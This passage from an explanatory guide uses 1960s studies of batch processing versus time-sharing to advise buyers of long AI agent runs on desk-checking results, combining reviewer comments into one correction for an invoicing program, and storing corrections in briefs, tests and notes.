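In the 1960s, computers were slow and expensive, and most programmers handed in a job and collected the results hours later, which was called batch processing. Nielsen, who used such systems in the 1970s and disliked them, describes long AI runs as the return of batch processing. The alternative was time-sharing, in which many people used one computer interactively from their own terminals. It needed more equipment and software, so researchers tested whether it saved programmers enough time to be worthwhile.

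*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) describes two of the first experiments. In one, 12 programmers, who averaged seven years' experience, each debugged a program that solved algebraic equations and a program that found a path through a maze. They each debugged one interactively and the other by handing in written requests and waiting two hours for each result. In the other experiment, nine trainees did two easier tasks. In the non-interactive version, they had to leave the system after every attempt and usually waited only minutes for another turn.

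Sackman later reviewed five experiments, including these two, for a conference of AFIPS (1968), a federation of computing societies. In one, Gold at MIT had 60 students look for the most profitable strategy in a simulated construction industry. In another, by Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig, four students each wrote four programs.

| Task | Hours, interactive | Hours, batch | Computer minutes, interactive | Computer minutes, batch |
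|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (professionals) | 34.5 | 50.2 | 21.1 | 15.1 |
| Maze (professionals) | 4.0 | 12.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Sorting (trainees) | 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Cube puzzle (trainees) | 9.2 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 14.6 |
| Construction (Gold) | 15.5 | 19.3 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| Four programs (Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig) | 94.5 | 45.6 | 92 | 101 |

Gold's interactive students also earned 16% more profit in the simulation than the batch group, at about the same total cost. According to the abstract of Gold's *Time-sharing and batch-processing*, the interactive group would probably have cost much less if it had stopped once it matched the batch group's results. When each attempt costs little, people may use the money they save to keep improving their answer.

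The experiment by Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig had the opposite result. The students finished in fewer days with time-sharing, but they worked twice as many hours and the total cost was about 50% higher. They were used to batch processing and kept working that way at the terminal.

In the fifth study, of 127 Stanford students, Smith compared normal batch processing with a version that returned results within minutes. Work took 3.0 days with the fast service and 3.7 with the normal one, but each run on the fast service used about 50% more computer time. The AFIPS review counts the shorter time as a saving in working hours, but the students spent less time waiting and logged slightly more minutes in every category of work with the fast service.

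Waiting may also explain much of the result for the professionals, because Sackman and colleagues counted the two-hour waits as working time. The batch group's extra 15.7 hours on the algebra program equal about eight waits, and its extra 8.3 hours on the maze equal about four. The difference in hours was statistically significant only after adjustments for coding skill, and the difference in computer time was never significant.

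In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson wrote that the experiment on the professionals had too small a sample for its figures to be more than a rough indication. The interactive system was also poor, because changing a single line meant processing the whole program again. This took 10 to 15 minutes at the terminal, when a better system needed about 10 seconds. The experiment may therefore have understated what good interactive tools could do.

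In Lampson's comparison, computer time cost about $350 an hour and a programmer at least $10 an hour. At those prices, the programmers' debugging hours cost more than twice as much as the computing, so Lampson gave limited support to the maxim "Don't think, compute." In the running example, a run costs 7.5 times as much as a review, so the same reasoning favours thinking first.

### Checking by hand before sending

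Critics of time-sharing said it made programmers careless. They argued that when computer time was scarce, programmers did more desk checking, which means reading a program on paper and working through examples by hand before submitting it.

The evidence that long waits make people more careful is mixed. Students in the Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig experiment compiled their programs 49 times with batch processing and 118 times with time-sharing. But Smith's students submitted nearly as many runs with the slow service as with the fast one (6.6 versus 7.1) and spent slightly less time preparing their first program. A long wait doesn't seem to make people careful automatically, so a buyer should plan a desk check as a separate step.

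The buyer can check a correction by hand by applying it to one real case. Suppose an order has three lines, each worth $3.336 after conversion from euros. The new program rounds each line to $3.34 and adds them up to get $10.02. The old program adds the exact amounts to get $10.008, then rounds to $10.01. If the buyer asks the agent to round only the total, the answer should be $10.01, which the buyer can confirm with a calculator.

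If 20 minutes of this costs $40, it pays for itself by lowering the chance of another $700 round by about six percentage points.

### Writing one correction from many comments

A list of comments in the order the reviewer wrote them makes a poor correction. It mixes serious faults with matters of taste, describes the same fault several times and may contain contradictions. None of the experiments above tested how to organise such a list, so this advice is based on the costs and on how agents tend to fail.

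Here are the eight comments on the invoicing program:

1. An invoice in euros is a cent too high.
2. A refund in Swiss francs is a cent too high.
3. The monthly total for foreign orders is $31 too high.
4. Subtract a cent from every euro invoice.
5. One invalid order stops the whole program.
6. Keep a full copy of every failed order in the error log.
7. Never store customers' addresses outside the database.
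8. Some function names are too long.

**Feedback should separate faults from preferences.** Comment 8 is a preference, because the brief didn't mention names and the program works with long ones. The agent should make this change last, and only if it breaks no tests. The buyer could also drop the comment, since every extra change could break something.

The buyer should look for causes that several comments share. The first three comments probably all arise because the program rounds every line after converting the currency. The buyer should describe that cause and give the three cases as evidence, because an agent given only the symptoms may patch each one separately. But the buyer should label the cause as a guess and ask the agent to confirm it, since a wrong diagnosis could send the agent to the wrong part of the program.

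**Comments that depend on a fault should be removed.** Comment 4, which asked the agent to subtract a cent, would have hidden the rounding fault in some invoices. Once the agent fixes the rounding, subtracting the cent would turn the correct $10.01 into $10.00. Batching makes this kind of mistake more likely, and the desk check catches it.

Comments 6 and 7 conflict because a full copy of a failed order includes the customer's address. The agent might follow either one or invent a compromise, so the buyer should settle the conflict, perhaps by having the log record only the order number and the reason for the failure.

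Ranking the remaining faults by harm means the agent will at least have fixed the worst ones if the run reaches its spending limit. Wrong amounts come first, then the invalid order, then the log. A repair that affects other repairs should also come early, even if the fault it fixes is less serious.

The buyer should tell the agent what must not change. Every invoice that already matches the old program's must still match, and the agent must not change the database or the tests.

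The final correction might read like this:

> Make these repairs in order. After each one, run all the tests and save your state.
>
> 1. Foreign orders are sometimes a cent wrong. We think the program rounds each line after conversion, while the old program rounds only the total. Confirm this before changing anything. The attached euro order should come to $10.01.
> 2. Report an invalid order and continue with the next one.
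> 3. In the error log, record only the order number and the reason for the failure.
> 4. Shorten the longest function names (optional).
>
> Invoices that match now must still match. Do not change the database or the tests. If a repair is unnecessary or conflicts with another, skip it and explain why.

When feedback is batched, the buyer can't react to the effects of the first repair. The last instruction partly makes up for this by letting the agent react instead, within limits the buyer has set.

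The buyer has turned eight comments into four repairs, which cost $600 to make and $400 to review. Sending the original eight comments together would have cost $1,400 and probably introduced a new error. If the buyer had sent them one at a time, the first three faults would have disappeared together and four rounds might have been enough, but those rounds would still have cost $2,800.

If a comment is about a design fault, such as amounts stored without their currencies, the buyer should send it in the first round, along with any comments that will still apply once the fault is fixed, and keep the rest for the second round.

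### Storing corrections for later runs

If the correction exists only in a message to the agent, the buyer may have to pay for it again. A new run from the original brief could easily round every line, as the first one did. The buyer should save each correction where later runs will use it.

| Where to store it | What belongs there | Example from the invoicing job |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Requirements for this job | "Round only the total, after converting the currency." |
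| Tests | Anything a machine can check | The euro order that should come to $10.01 |
| Saved notes | Rules that apply to many jobs | "Never put customers' addresses in a log." |
| Training data | Many examples of the same kind of correction | The faulty code, the comment and the repaired code |

One correction can go in several places. The rounding rule belongs in the brief, so that the agent has it from the start, and in the tests, so that a test fails if the agent breaks it. A second rounding test, in a different currency, should go in the hidden tests.

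Saved notes, a file that the agent reads at the start of every run, help but aren't enough. In the crystal experiment, older models that kept no record of their earlier proposals first repeated one after 35 to 91 attempts, while GPT-5.4, which had the complete list, first repeated one after 297 on average. But smaller versions of GPT-5.4 had the same list and repeated themselves much more often, so an agent may read a note and still not follow it. A test is safer than a note wherever the buyer can write one.

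Notes also need pruning. In the experiments on clarifying questions, irrelevant details sometimes made agents do worse, and a rule from one job can be wrong for the next. For example, "Round only the total" would be wrong in a country whose tax law requires rounding every line. Each note should therefore include the jobs it covers, the reason for it and the date somebody last checked it.

Recording the reason for a correction also helps the buyer. Nielsen recommends that a finished result begin with a short reminder of what the user asked for, which approach the AI took and why. A correction can include the same information. Without it, someone who finds the rounding rule six months later can't tell whether it is still needed.

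Training a model on corrections is rarely practical for someone who buys a few large runs. The critics that judged machine-learning ideas, for example, were trained on about 26,000 tested changes. A company that runs thousands of smaller jobs might collect enough corrections. It should save the original work and the accepted repair with each comment, and leave out repairs nobody has checked, because a model trained on them could learn the reviewer's mistakes.

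Storing a correction usually costs much less than making it again. If a test takes ten minutes to write and costs $20, and the same fault would cost $700 to repair and review, the test pays for itself when the fault has more than about a 3% chance of coming back.
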